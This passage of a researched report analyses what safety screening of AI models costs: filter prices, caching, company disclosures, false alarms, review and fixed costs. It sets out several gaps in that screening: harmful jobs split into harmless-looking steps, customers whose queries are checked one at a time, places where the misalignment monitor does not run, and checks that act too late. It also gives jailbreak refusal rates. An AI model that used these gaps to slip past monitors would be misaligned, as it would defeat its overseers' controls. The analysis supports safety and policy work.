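Guardrails adds more than 10% to the cost of serving any model priced below about $2.34 and $11.69, including mid-priced models such as GPT-6.2 Sol. Model Armor adds 10% or more only on very cheap models. Franzen lists September 2026 prices for cheap and mid-priced models, and Model Armor would cost less than serving any of them. It would add 53% to the cost of serving the cheapest, a version of Meta's Muse Spark priced at $0.10 and $0.20.

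Some models cross these lines when their prices change. On GPT-5.6 Luna, which cost $0.20 and $1.20, an hour of the chatbot's answers cost 46 cents, and the content filter cost 98% as much. GPT-6 Luna cut the cost of serving to 19 cents in September, which raised the filter to 234% of it. DeepSeek doubles the price of its V4.1 Flash model at peak hours, so the filter costs about as much as serving at peak and nearly twice as much off-peak.

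### Batch discounts and caching

Providers charge less when customers can wait. OpenAI halves the price of GPT-6.2 Astra for batch jobs, which it runs when it has spare capacity. It also takes 30% off for background requests that it can finish within two hours and 40% off for those it can finish within eight. Google Cloud halves most Gemini prices for batch work.

An overnight job that sorts customer emails can use these discounts, but a support chatbot can't. If the job had as much text per query as the chatbot, Astra's batch price would be $7.70 per 1,000 queries. Guardrails would then add 5.8% instead of 2.9%, because AWS lists no batch price for its filters. Screening with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b would still add 0.9%, because AWS halves that model's price for batch work too.

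The discount on cached input (stored text that an agent's model has already read) has a larger effect. Astra's cached input costs $0.40 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal price. Claude Fable 5.2's costs $0.20, a fortieth of the normal price (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*).

The table uses the agent step from earlier, with 30,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, on GPT-6.2 Astra. With caching, 29,000 of the input tokens are already cached, and reading and storing the other 1,000 costs $10 per million tokens.

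| Screen | Price per step | Share of serving without caching ($0.28) | Share of serving with caching ($0.062) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails, all text | $0.0186 | 6.6% | 30% |
| Model Armor, all text | $0.0031 | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, all text | $0.0023 | 0.8% | 3.7% |
| Guardrails, new text only | $0.0012 | 0.4% | 1.9% |

Caching cuts the price of the agent's step by 78% but doesn't change the price of screening it. An agent on an expensive model can therefore have a screening overhead of 30%. The chatbot would reach that overhead only on a model costing about $0.78 and $3.90.

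This overhead rose with OpenAI's latest release. On the previous model, cached input cost a tenth of the normal price, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Guardrails would have added 20% to the cost of the same step. On GPT-6.2 Astra, normal input and output are 20% cheaper, while cached input is 60% cheaper.

Screening only the new text at each step cuts the Guardrails bill by 94%, but the filter then checks the task in fragments. An attacker who splits a harmful job into harmless-looking steps has a better chance of getting it through. A developer could screen the new text at every step and the full history at every tenth step, which would add about 5%.

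### Why list prices are a poor guide to cost

List prices include a profit margin, which can change much faster than computing costs. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (December 2024) announced an 80% cut in the price of the content filter. Before the cut, the chatbot's filter would have cost $2.25 an hour. AWS's computing costs are unlikely to have fallen 80% all at once, so the old price was probably well above cost, unless AWS now sells the filter at a loss to attract customers.

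The price has stayed at $0.15 since then. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) introduced a version that handles misspellings better and supports up to 60 languages. AWS charges the same for both versions, even if one needs more computing than the other.

The price of screening also depends on location. *Amazon Bedrock pricing*, the price list on AWS's separate European site, gives about €0.26 per 1,000 text units for the older version, which would be over 70% more even at one dollar to the euro. Model prices vary less by location. The price tracker *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) shows Bedrock charging 10% extra to run Astra in a particular American region.

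Promotional prices change the ratio of screening cost to model cost, even when the computing stays the same. Google sells Gemini 3.7 Flash for $0.75 and $3.75 until the end of 2026 and will then double both prices, which will lower Guardrails from 31% of the cost of serving the chatbot on that model to 16%. OpenAI has sold GPT-5.6 Sol directly at a promotional $4 and $20. Guardrails adds 5.8% at those prices, compared with 3.6% on Bedrock in August.

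Rounding raises the price of screening short texts. The chatbot's average exchange has 1,700 characters, but AWS charges for three 1,000-character units. Without rounding, the filter would cost about 26 cents an hour instead of 45. A one-word question costs as much to screen as a long paragraph, so rounding affects simple chatbots most, and these are also the most likely to use a cheap model. It makes almost no difference to an agent that reads 30,000 tokens at a time.

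AWS also sells the parts of the filter separately through another interface, at $0.07 per 1,000 text units to check for harmful content and $0.08 to check for attacks on the model's instructions. A developer could check everything for harmful content and only the questions for attacks, for 29 cents an hour.

Even the lowest of these prices is far above the computing cost in some experiments. Majhi and colleagues put the cost of the LightGBM classifier at $2.77 per million prompts. Screening a million of the chatbot's queries would cost about $43 with Model Armor and $450 with Guardrails. Part of the difference probably pays for better classifiers and for checking answers as well as prompts. The rest covers support, spare capacity and profit, but the companies don't publish the proportions.

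The 1,400% overhead on Gemma is therefore a problem for a developer who buys both services at list price, but it is a poor guide to what a host would pay to screen its own traffic with a probe.

An expensive model's list price usually includes some screening. Anthropic runs its own classifiers on Fable 5.2 and doesn't charge separately for them. A developer who adds Guardrails is buying a second screen, perhaps to keep a children's homework helper away from topics that Anthropic allows.

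### Why a company would give screening away

OpenAI has to pay for the computing behind its free endpoint out of other revenue. One reason to do so is that OpenAI may get some of the blame if a customer's chatbot uses its model to help someone commit a crime. The developer of a small app may have little to lose and might not pay even a few cents an hour for a screen.

The decision rule gives a rough idea of when this is worthwhile. Suppose running the endpoint costs OpenAI as much as Google charges for Model Armor, which is probably an overestimate. If one query in 100,000 is harmful and the endpoint leads developers to stop 90% of those, it pays for itself when the average harmful answer costs OpenAI at least about $4.70. If only a tenth of developers act on the scores, that threshold rises to about $47.

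Free screening can also help sell answers, because a bank that worries about what its chatbot might write may not launch one without a filter. If the bank's chatbot has the same traffic as Amazon's example and runs on GPT-6.2 Sol, it brings the model's seller $3.85 an hour. If half of that goes on computing, the rest would cover free screening for about 45 chatbots at Model Armor's price. The same chatbot on GPT-6 Luna would cover only about two. A company with expensive models can therefore afford to give screening away much more easily than a host that sells only cheap ones, whose customers are the most sensitive to the price of screening.

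Some screening is too cheap to be worth billing for. AWS gives away filters that match particular words or patterns, which need almost no computing, and charges for those that need a trained model. Google's free allowance lets developers try Model Armor without a budget. Google's larger security subscriptions include 3 billion tokens a month, enough for nine chatbots like Amazon's running day and night. A company that already subscribes pays nothing extra to screen another query until it reaches the limit.

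A free screen still takes the developer some work and the user some time. OpenAI's endpoint returns scores but doesn't block anything, so the developer has to choose thresholds and write the code that acts on them. Unless the developer checks the question separately first, the model generates its answer even when the question gets a high score. The scores for an answer arrive only once it is complete, so an app that withholds harmful text has to make users wait.

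The categories are also broad. The endpoint has one for advice on illegal acts, with shoplifting as OpenAI's example, and another for illegal acts that involve violence or getting a weapon. It has none specifically for biological weapons or computer attacks, which Anthropic and Google built their probes to catch. A developer who wants to screen for those has to pay for another product, write a policy for a guard model, or rely on the main model's provider.

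## Company disclosures: what is screened in production, and how much compute it takes

OpenAI uses classifiers like the one behind its free endpoint on its own products, partly to select content for Safety Reasoner, a screen that takes more compute and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some launches. In January 2026, Anthropic reported an overhead of roughly 1% for its own screening.

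### How Safety Reasoner works

Safety Reasoner checks content against a written policy, and the guard model gpt-oss-safeguard is a public version of the same approach. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for reaching the same verdicts as human experts.

An ordinary classifier learns a policy indirectly, from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. Safety Reasoner is given the policy itself, so OpenAI can edit the policy and apply it in less time than retraining would take. This avoids some of the fixed cost of training but raises the marginal cost of screening each item. It makes sense when the rules change often, as they do just after a launch, but not once the rules have settled and traffic is heavy.

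Extra computing doesn't always improve accuracy much. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which each model applied several policies at once and scored only if it got all of them right. Safety Reasoner did so 52% of the time, and GPT-5 with reasoning turned on did so 43% of the time. On a public collection of chatbot queries, their F1 scores were nearly equal, at 0.813 and 0.810. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

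How much Safety Reasoner screens depends on the product. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers flag content on the topic, and Safety Reasoner screens only what they flag. OpenAI sets these classifiers to miss as little as possible, because Safety Reasoner can clear harmless content they flag. For images and for Sora 2, OpenAI's 2025 video model, Safety Reasoner checks the output step by step during generation and can stop it partway. In some other cases, it runs in the background so that users don't have to wait. OpenAI can still intervene if Safety Reasoner finds something unsafe, but the user may already have read part of the answer.

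### Reconciling 16% with 1%

The two companies' percentages have different denominators. OpenAI doesn't define "total compute". If it means serving and screening together, a 16% share is a screening overhead of 19% (16 ÷ 84), not far below the 23.7% of Anthropic's first classifiers. If the total also includes training, the overhead relative to serving is higher. Anthropic compares its screening only with the compute used to serve Claude Opus 4.0, which is a large amount and so lowers the percentage.

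The figures also cover different harms. Anthropic's covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's covers at least biology and self-harm, and probably everything its image and video policies forbid.

Reasoning makes each check more expensive. For the short chat turn used earlier, with 1,000 tokens of input and 300 of output, a single-pass classifier reads 1,300 tokens and writes almost nothing. A reasoning model that also reads a 1,000-token policy and writes 200 tokens costs about two and a half times as much, if both models have the same price per input token and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens.

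Even so, a 19% overhead suggests that Safety Reasoner ran on a large share of queries. It would have to run on nearly all of them if each run used a fifth as much compute as serving the query, and on about one in five if each run used as much compute as serving. The probe in Anthropic's system escalated only 5.5% of queries. Images and video may account for much of the difference, because repeated checks add up. If each check used 2% of the compute needed to make an image, ten checks would add 20%.

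Finally, 16% is a maximum, and OpenAI probably reached it soon after a launch. The company often starts with strict policies and heavier use of Safety Reasoner, then adjusts as it learns how people use the model. It did much the same with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and the company planned to reduce the effect on harmless users over time. Anthropic's system, by contrast, was tested on a month of ordinary traffic to a model already in use.

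On a chat turn that costs half a cent to compute, a 1% overhead is $0.00005, the same as in the earlier example, where screening breaks even at a loss of about $5.60 per harmful answer. A 19% overhead raises the break-even loss to about $106. OpenAI was willing to pay that much, at least for a while, which suggests that it either expected a harmful answer to be costly or gave some weight to harm suffered by other people.

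OpenAI has since added some checks that use less compute and others that use more. In July 2026 it introduced activation classifiers, its name for probes. In September it added a monitor for misalignment, which here means an agent acting outside its user's instructions, for example by deleting files it wasn't asked to delete. The monitor covers most work in which GPT-6 Astra uses tools, and the overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the compute it uses only as "significant". The monitor doesn't screen for misuse, but it uses computing capacity that could otherwise serve customers.

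### What OpenAI screens

OpenAI scans all conversations with its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models for content related to biological or chemical weapons or to cyberattacks. A fast classifier flags messages on either topic. For flagged messages, a safety reasoner similar to gpt-oss-safeguard identifies what kind of help the answer gives and blocks the answer if the risk is high.

In a test on deliberately difficult examples, the OpenAI system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. It should catch a larger share in ordinary traffic, where fewer cases are borderline.

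GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra also have activation classifiers for higher-risk uses. If the model's activations suggest that it may be about to write something harmful, the system stops showing the user the answer while a separate check runs. The answer then resumes or ends. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the three, doesn't have these classifiers. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the same safeguards as their predecessors, so GPT-6 Luna presumably lacks the classifiers too.

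Coverage can also depend on how a developer connects to the model. OpenAI doesn't run Astra's misalignment monitor on Chat Completions, an interface through which the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. On the newer Responses interface, some requests aren't linked to earlier ones. The monitor still checks these and can send the customer an alert, but it can't follow the whole task or pause it automatically.

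OpenAI devotes more resources to screening suspicious accounts. If its systems rate an account as high-risk for cyberattacks, the model refuses a wider range of requests and the monitors process more of the surrounding conversation. An account that crosses certain thresholds gets a deeper automated review, and sometimes a human one.

### What Anthropic screens

Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model for high-volume work, has the same chemical and biological filters as Claude Opus 5, a much larger model. Anthropic (2026) explains in its Transparency Hub, a set of public summaries of its safety work, that it treats Haiku as able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same filters for the same reason.

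Claude Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards, which also restrict some biology research that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic left these off Haiku and Sonnet because it judged both to be well below Opus 5.5 at the kind of work needed to develop a new weapon. Both struggled with long, open-ended research tasks. Anthropic gave a similar reason for the lighter cybersecurity safeguards on an earlier model, Sonnet 5, which it described as significantly less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5.

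The evidence for these judgments is uneven. Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.9 on Anthropic's general capability index, close to Opus 5.5's 169.1, so the case for lighter screening depends on the specific weaknesses in research. Anthropic assessed Haiku's weapons-related ability only with automated tests, without the human experts and participants it uses for its most advanced models.

The table summarizes real-time screening and data storage for models that the two companies released between July and November 2026.

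| Model | Checks while the model answers | Content kept for later review | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | Topic classifier and safety reasoner; activation classifiers for higher-risk uses | Up to 30 days by default on the API | Looser limits for vetted users; zero retention for approved customers |
| GPT-6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Luna | Topic classifier and safety reasoner | Up to 30 days by default on the API | Same |
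| Claude Fable 5.2 | Strong biology and cybersecurity classifiers | At least 30 days by default | Temporary zero retention for eligible businesses |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Fewer restrictions than Fable | At least 30 days by default | Approved partners only |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Broad chemical and biological filters; cybersecurity classifiers | Depends on the contract | Zero retention for eligible customers |
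| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5's chemical and biological filters | Depends on the contract | Zero retention for eligible customers |

### Customers who keep their data private

Under a zero-data-retention contract, a provider deletes prompts and answers after processing them. This limits later review, but neither company turns off its real-time checks. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the usual safety systems for these customers assess each interaction separately. They could therefore miss a harmful task split across many queries.

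By default, OpenAI keeps records of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Customers need its approval to have their content left out of these records, and they then become responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's rules. Some services, including audio transcription and the free moderation endpoint, have no such records for any customer.

In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to review these customers' traffic over time. Automated systems look for patterns across related queries, while the text stays on the customer's own servers or in storage that only the customer can unlock. OpenAI's staff receive a short warning about the type of risk, without the text. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for some models, after written notice. If it does so to investigate a severe risk, its staff may read the content its classifiers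 flag.

These privacy promises do not cover images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI scans uploaded images for such material and keeps suspected cases for human review, whatever the contract says, because the law requires it to report them. This is consistent with the fourth prediction, that legal duties increase screening even when computing costs stay the same.

Anthropic has stricter rules for its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Its *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for them, including when customers reach them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic bases this requirement on the same weakness of checking queries one at a time. On Bedrock, according to AWS's documentation, a request to Fable 5 fails if the customer's settings don't allow data sharing with the model's provider.

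*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that businesses objected that they couldn't use the models with sensitive information. Anthropic then offered eligible customers temporary zero retention on Fable for their internal applications. It plans to replace this with a system that can keep the monitoring data in the customer's cloud storage. The real-time classifiers still run on all this traffic. For customers with zero retention on other Claude models, Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results but not the text.

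Privacy and the risk of losing customers explain these exemptions better than computing costs do. The exemptions go to approved businesses, many of them presumably large, and cover expensive models as well as cheap ones.

### Vetted researchers

Biologists and security specialists often need answers that a screen would block. OpenAI lets them apply for trusted access, which allows a wider range of answers. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a working demonstration of a security flaw under its normal safeguards, and 92% under a trusted-access program called Daybreak Blue. The Next Web reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted users, completed 95% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests, compared with 1.5% for ordinary Sol.

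OpenAI continues to monitor these users and to block the most dangerous requests, so trusting them saves little or no computing, but it does avoid turning away legitimate work. Anthropic went further with Mythos 5, lifting the relevant safeguards but limiting access to selected users. A provider that vets its customers should receive a smaller share of harmful queries, so under the decision rule it has less reason to block. But someone who steals an account could do more damage, which may be why OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue.

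### Do large models get screened?

The first prediction was that hosts would almost always screen their own large models. OpenAI and Anthropic both do, at least for weapons and cyberattacks, even when a customer pays for privacy. Google has added cyber probes to its Gemini products. These disclosures cover only three developers, and we can't tell from them whether others, such as Meta and xAI, screen as much.

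Danger could also explain the pattern. The most expensive models are usually the most capable, so a company that cared only about preventing harm would also screen them most heavily. For example, Anthropic retains the most data on its most expensive models, where storage and review add the smallest percentage to the total cost, but it chose those models for greater retention because of their capabilities.

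### Do small models get less?

The second prediction was that screening would be limited where the served model is as small as the classifier. Haiku and Luna are counterexamples because both have real-time screening for biological and chemical weapons, although they lack an additional layer.

Cascades probably help to make this affordable. Suppose Haiku 5.5 uses the type of cascade that Anthropic tested in January, with a second-stage classifier as large as Haiku itself. Running that classifier on every query would add 89% to the cost of the average exchange in Anthropic's first study. If a probe sends it only 5.5% of traffic, the classifier would add about 5%. Similarly, at the list prices given earlier, running gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on every query from Amazon's example chatbot would add 73% to the cost of serving the chatbot on GPT-6 Luna, while screening one query in twenty would add less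 than 4%.

Luna's missing layer is harder to explain by compute use, because a probe takes less compute than any other check. OpenAI says it matched the safeguards to each model's capabilities. That explanation is plausible for cybersecurity, where the company described Sol and Terra, but not Luna, as able to find vulnerabilities and pieces of attacks. It is less convincing for biology. On a test of troubleshooting virus experiments, GPT-6 Luna scored 49.1% and GPT-6 Sol 50.6%, both far above OpenAI's warning level of 31%, though Luna scored about ten points lower than Sol on two other biology tests.

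Luna is also easier to trick into giving dangerous biological help. When OpenAI turned off the safeguards outside the model and tried a fixed set of jailbreaks for severe biological harm, Luna refused 73% of them, Sol 81% and Astra 98%. A separate screen would therefore have to catch more attacks on Luna than on Sol or Astra.

Fixed cost may be part of the answer, because OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. GPT-6 Luna's list prices are a twentieth of GPT-6.2 Sol's, so at the same percentage margin, Luna would have to process twenty times as many tokens as Sol to pay for the same work. Luna may well get that much traffic, so this is only a possibility. Each alarm would also trigger a second check, which takes up a larger share of a small model's budget.

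The disclosures mostly cover screening for weapons and cyberattacks, where danger and price tend to rise together. Disclosures about screening for harassment and simple scams would make it easier to tell whether lower danger explains the gap.

### Do providers ration the expensive checks?

The fifth prediction, that providers would ration or delay the stages that use the most resources, has the strongest support. OpenAI says that reasoning checks take too much time and compute to run easily on all content, so it puts smaller classifiers first and runs some checks in the background. Human reviewers see only some of the accounts its systems flag. For certain customers whose data it stores encrypted, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review.

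Delayed screening can fail to prevent harm. Astra's misalignment monitor runs alongside the agent, and OpenAI warns that harmful actions can take place before the monitor intervenes. Similarly, a user can receive a dangerous answer before a check that runs in the background flags it.

The prediction also included tighter rationing of screening when chips are scarce. OpenAI's launches are evidence against this, because the company uses Safety Reasoner most heavily in a new model's first weeks, when demand is presumably high. A company that simply cut screening whenever chips ran short would use it less then. The decision rule can still explain OpenAI's behaviour if the company is least sure at launch how many queries are harmful and how much damage they could do.

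### What the companies leave out

Almost all of these figures come from the companies themselves. OpenAI hasn't identified the launches behind its 16% figure or given an average. Its description of its safeguards is a public summary of an internal report and omits details that could help attackers. Two models described as having the same filters may still use different thresholds.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of unintended behaviour by its models from very low to low, because recently disclosed incidents during cybersecurity testing had made the company less certain. The estimate concerns harmful behaviour by Claude rather than misuse by customers, so the change is only indirect evidence about the classifiers in the table.

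## The cost of a flag: false alarms, human review and fixed costs

The percentages that OpenAI and Anthropic publish cover only the computing that screening uses. When a screen flags a query, the provider may also have to pay someone to review it, and may face a complaint or lose the customer. These costs can be much larger than the cost of computing, because nearly all flags are false alarms.

### Why most flags are false

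Suppose one query in 100,000 is harmful, and a screen catches 90% of harmful queries and flags 0.05% of harmless ones. For every 100,000 queries, it flags an average of 0.9 harmful ones and 50 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the queries it flags are harmful.

Catching every harmful query would raise the share of flags that are real only from 1.8% to 2.0%. For half the flags to be real, the screen's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1/55 of the one assumed. The result depends mostly on how rare misuse is. If one query in 1,000 were harmful, 64% of the same screen's flags would be real.

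The small service described earlier, with 10 million queries a month, would get about 5,000 false flags and 90 real ones. At an assumed $1 per flag, these would cost about $5,100 a month, ten times the $500 the service spends on computing for the screen. In the decision rule, a 0.05% flag rate at $1 per flag adds $0.0005 to the cost of each query, which raises the provider's break-even loss from about $5.60 to about $61 per harmful answer.

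False alarms cost money even when nobody reviews them. Anthropic's weapons classifiers block flagged queries automatically, so the main cost of a false alarm is the business lost by annoying a customer. If one wrongly blocked customer in 100 cancels a $20-a-month subscription that would have lasted another year, and half the money would have been profit, each false alarm costs an average of $1.20 in lost profit. The loss is larger with agents, since a false alarm that ends the $14 agent's task halfway through wastes about $7 of the customer's money.

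### What reviewers cost

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models on 1,500 social media videos. The researchers work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos. Reviewers watched up to the first minute of each video and decided, for example, whether it featured alcohol or drugs. Professional reviewers cost $974, or 65 cents a video, and had an F1 score of 0.98. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite cost $28, or just under 2 cents a video, and scored 0.91. GPT-4o cost more than Flash-Lite, at $419, but scored lower, at 0.87.

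More than half the videos belonged to the category the reviewers were looking for, which makes all the reviewers' flags look more reliable than they would be in a queue of mostly false alarms. The published scores imply that people wrongly flagged about 2.4% of the other videos, and Flash-Lite about 17%. If the small service's reviewers made mistakes at the same rates, people working alone would uphold 87 of the 90 real flags and 120 of the 5,000 false ones each month, at a cost of about $3,300.

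If Flash-Lite checked the flags first and people read only the 950 or so that it upheld, the bill would fall to about $710. The reviewers would uphold 83 real flags and about 21 false ones. This assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers', but both would probably make mistakes on the same borderline queries.

*AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026), a blog post, describes a test by Alejandro Acelas and colleagues of how well language models vet people who order potentially dangerous DNA. Vetting, which includes checking employers, email addresses, sanctions lists and publications, cost $14.04 per customer by hand and $1.18 with AI help. The best model passed 90% of the checks, compared with about 80% for people, though the test covered only 41 customer profiles.

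The table applies these prices to the earlier example, with a screen costing $0.00005 per query and a 0.05% flag rate. None of the prices comes from an AI provider's own review queue.

| How the provider handles a flag | Cost per flag | Break-even loss per harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| At no cost | $0 | $5.60 |
| A model reviews it, at the price of a video | $0.02 | $6.60 |
| A person reviews it, at the price of a video | $0.65 | $42 |
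| A model vets the customer and a person decides | $1.18 | $71 |
| A person vets the customer | $14.04 | $790 |
| A specialist spends nearly two hours on it | $100 | $5,600 |

Automated review can therefore make flags almost free, as long as no person has to approve the result. In the DNA test, the models' work cost about 23 cents per customer. The other 95 cents paid for roughly a minute of a person's time, at $54 an hour. If the price of AI fell tenfold, the total would fall from $1.18 to about 97 cents. Cheaper computing doesn't reduce wages or the cost of losing customers, so these make up a growing share of the cost of screening.

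### Human review on a large scale

Moderating hate speech on social media gives some idea of what human review costs a large company. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022, in eight languages. About 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, 290 times the rate of harmful queries assumed here.

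Even at that rate, no automatic system the researchers tried could catch most of the hate without flagging a lot of harmless text. The models were better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% they scored highest, so a moderator reviewing that group would read roughly 22 tweets for each hateful one.

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated moderators who earn $20 an hour, adjusted for local prices, and start with tweets that are likely to be hateful and already popular. Preventing 80% of exposure to hateful tweets would have cost about $400 million, or 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue. The researchers consider this an upper estimate because they assumed slower review than platforms probably use. The number of moderators that Twitter's owner later reported would have prevented only about a quarter of the exposure. The researchers conclude that the technology is good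 enough to remove much more hate, and that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money.

Moderators can ignore a hateful tweet that nobody reads, but an AI provider would find this kind of triage harder, because a dangerous answer can do harm even if only one person reads it.

### Bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many owners appeal. The figures in the table come from its *Platform Security* (2025), its later update covering the second half of 2025, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

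| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose about eightfold between the last two periods, and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. This suggests that its enforcement became less accurate as it expanded, although the company may also have become more willing to admit mistakes. Some bans were for breaking its commercial terms or using Claude from an unsupported country, so the total isn't a count of dangerous users.

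The true error rate is hard to estimate. At least 0.4% of the 2026 bans were wrong, since Anthropic reversed that many. If people who didn't appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, the error rate would be 10.6%, or 1.2 million accounts. The true rate is probably well below that, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

Reviewing all 398,000 appeals by hand, at half an hour each and $54 an hour, would cost about $11 million, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. Giving every banned account the same review would cost over $300 million. By waiting for appeals, the company reviews only about 3.5% of its bans, but it loses any wrongly banned customer who doesn't appeal.

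Some flags need much less judgment. Anthropic made 15,079 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, and 84% of them came from comparing uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. This method can't identify a new question about a pathogen because it only matches known material.

### Blocked researchers and slower answers

People who study harmful material are especially likely to trigger a screen. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Naveed and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models identified rude, intolerant or threatening posts on the social network Bluesky. Microsoft's content filters blocked 597 prompts sent to GPT-4o through its cloud across the three tests, and Google's filters blocked one prompt sent to Gemini. Many of the posts were offensive, but the researchers only wanted the models to classify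 them.

A biologist or security engineer whose legitimate question is blocked has to rephrase it, apply for special access or use another model. If that takes ten minutes and their time costs $54 an hour, the false alarm costs their employer $9. The provider doesn't pay this, so counting only the provider's costs can understate the cost of a false alarm, just as it can understate the cost of a harmful answer.

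Screening can also slow down every answer. *GMP* (2026), a test of models as content moderators, finds that the strongest models may be too slow and expensive to use in real time, and that mid-sized ones can handle most routine cases. OpenRouter estimates, as noted earlier, that a 10% longer wait for the first token reduces use by only about 1%. The small service would still lose about $1,900 a month in profit from that reduction, nearly four times the cost of the screen's computing. If a cascade delays only one query in twenty, the loss falls to about $100.

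### Fixed costs and scale

A provider also has to pay to build and maintain the screen, and most of that cost is labor. Anthropic's January 2026 study by Cunningham and colleagues has 29 authors, 15 of whom worked on infrastructure or monitoring. At an assumed $100 an hour, the more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming on the final system would have cost about $174,000, excluding any prizes. Attackers keep finding new methods, so the provider has to repeat some of this work each year.

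Labelled examples are expensive because misuse is rare. Tonneau and colleagues collected 1.6 million labels, which would have cost about $178,000 at 20 seconds per label and $20 an hour. If one query in 100,000 is harmful, a provider reading random queries at the same rate would spend about $11,000 to find one harmful query. This helps explain why Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic examples. It can also save on labels by using a large classifier to label examples for a probe, which worked about as well in its tests.

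Someone has to write the rules, and people disagree about what they mean. In the Bluesky study, two researchers and the network's own moderators agreed only 83–92% of the time on whether a post was rude. The provider also needs staff to respond when a screen fails, and keeping one person on duty day and night takes more than four full-time employees.

Suppose a large provider spends $5 million a year on all this, most of it on 15 engineers at $300,000 each. A small host that uses a free guard model might spend $20,000 setting it up and maintaining it. Both budgets are guesses, but the effect of scale is so large that the exact amounts hardly matter.

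| Fixed cost per query | 1 billion queries a day | 10 million a month | 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own system, $5 million a year | 0.0014 cents | 4.2 cents | $1.37 |
| Free guard model, $20,000 a year | Almost nothing | 0.017 cents | 0.55 cents |

At a billion queries a day, the $5 million system adds only about $1.50 to the break-even loss per harmful answer. At 10,000 a day, it adds about $152,000, because the host receives only about 37 harmful queries a year. The free guard model cuts that to about $610, but screening still costs half a cent per query, which is more than many small models cost to run.

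Building a screen costs less per query at larger scale, but the cost of having people review flags doesn't fall in the same way. If 0.05% of queries are flagged and each flag takes five minutes to review, the small host gets five flags a day, which one employee could review in under half an hour. The large provider gets 500,000, which would take about 5,200 people working eight-hour days and cost roughly $300 million a year. A large provider can afford to build a screen but has to automate what happens after a flag. A small host can review flags by hand but may struggle to afford the screen, and its employee may not know enough virology to judge the flags.

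Free models are now good enough to make the second option realistic for some harms. Chou and colleagues found that three open-weight models, each small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, were about as accurate as leading closed models without extra training. They passed 91–100% of harmless posts.

When misuse is rare, a guard model that correctly passes 99% of harmless queries would still raise too many false alarms. A host with 10,000 queries a day would get about 100 false flags daily and one real one about every 11 days. Reviewing the flags at five minutes each and $20 an hour would cost about $61,000 a year, three times the assumed cost of running the guard model. Developers of a shared guard model could reduce the review cost by setting its thresholds on ordinary traffic, so that each small host didn't have to pay for the same work.

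### The same problem in gene synthesis

Companies that make DNA to order have faced these costs for longer. They compare each ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check whether the customer has a good reason to want it. In *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*, Diggans and Leproust (2019) reported that at their company, Twist Bioscience, and its competitors, the price of DNA fell as production grew, but the cost of screening stayed relatively fixed and so made up more of the total. False alarms limited how far that cost could fall, because interpreting a match generally took someone with a PhD in bioinformatics.

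Reviewing flagged orders seems to take most of the time spent on DNA screening. In his funding request, *AI to screen DNA orders*, Acelas quotes a 2015 estimate that follow-up with customers took 87% of that time. Companies told him that one flagged order could take trained staff several hours. According to the blog post on his later study, vetting a customer costs about ten times as much per order as checking the sequence.

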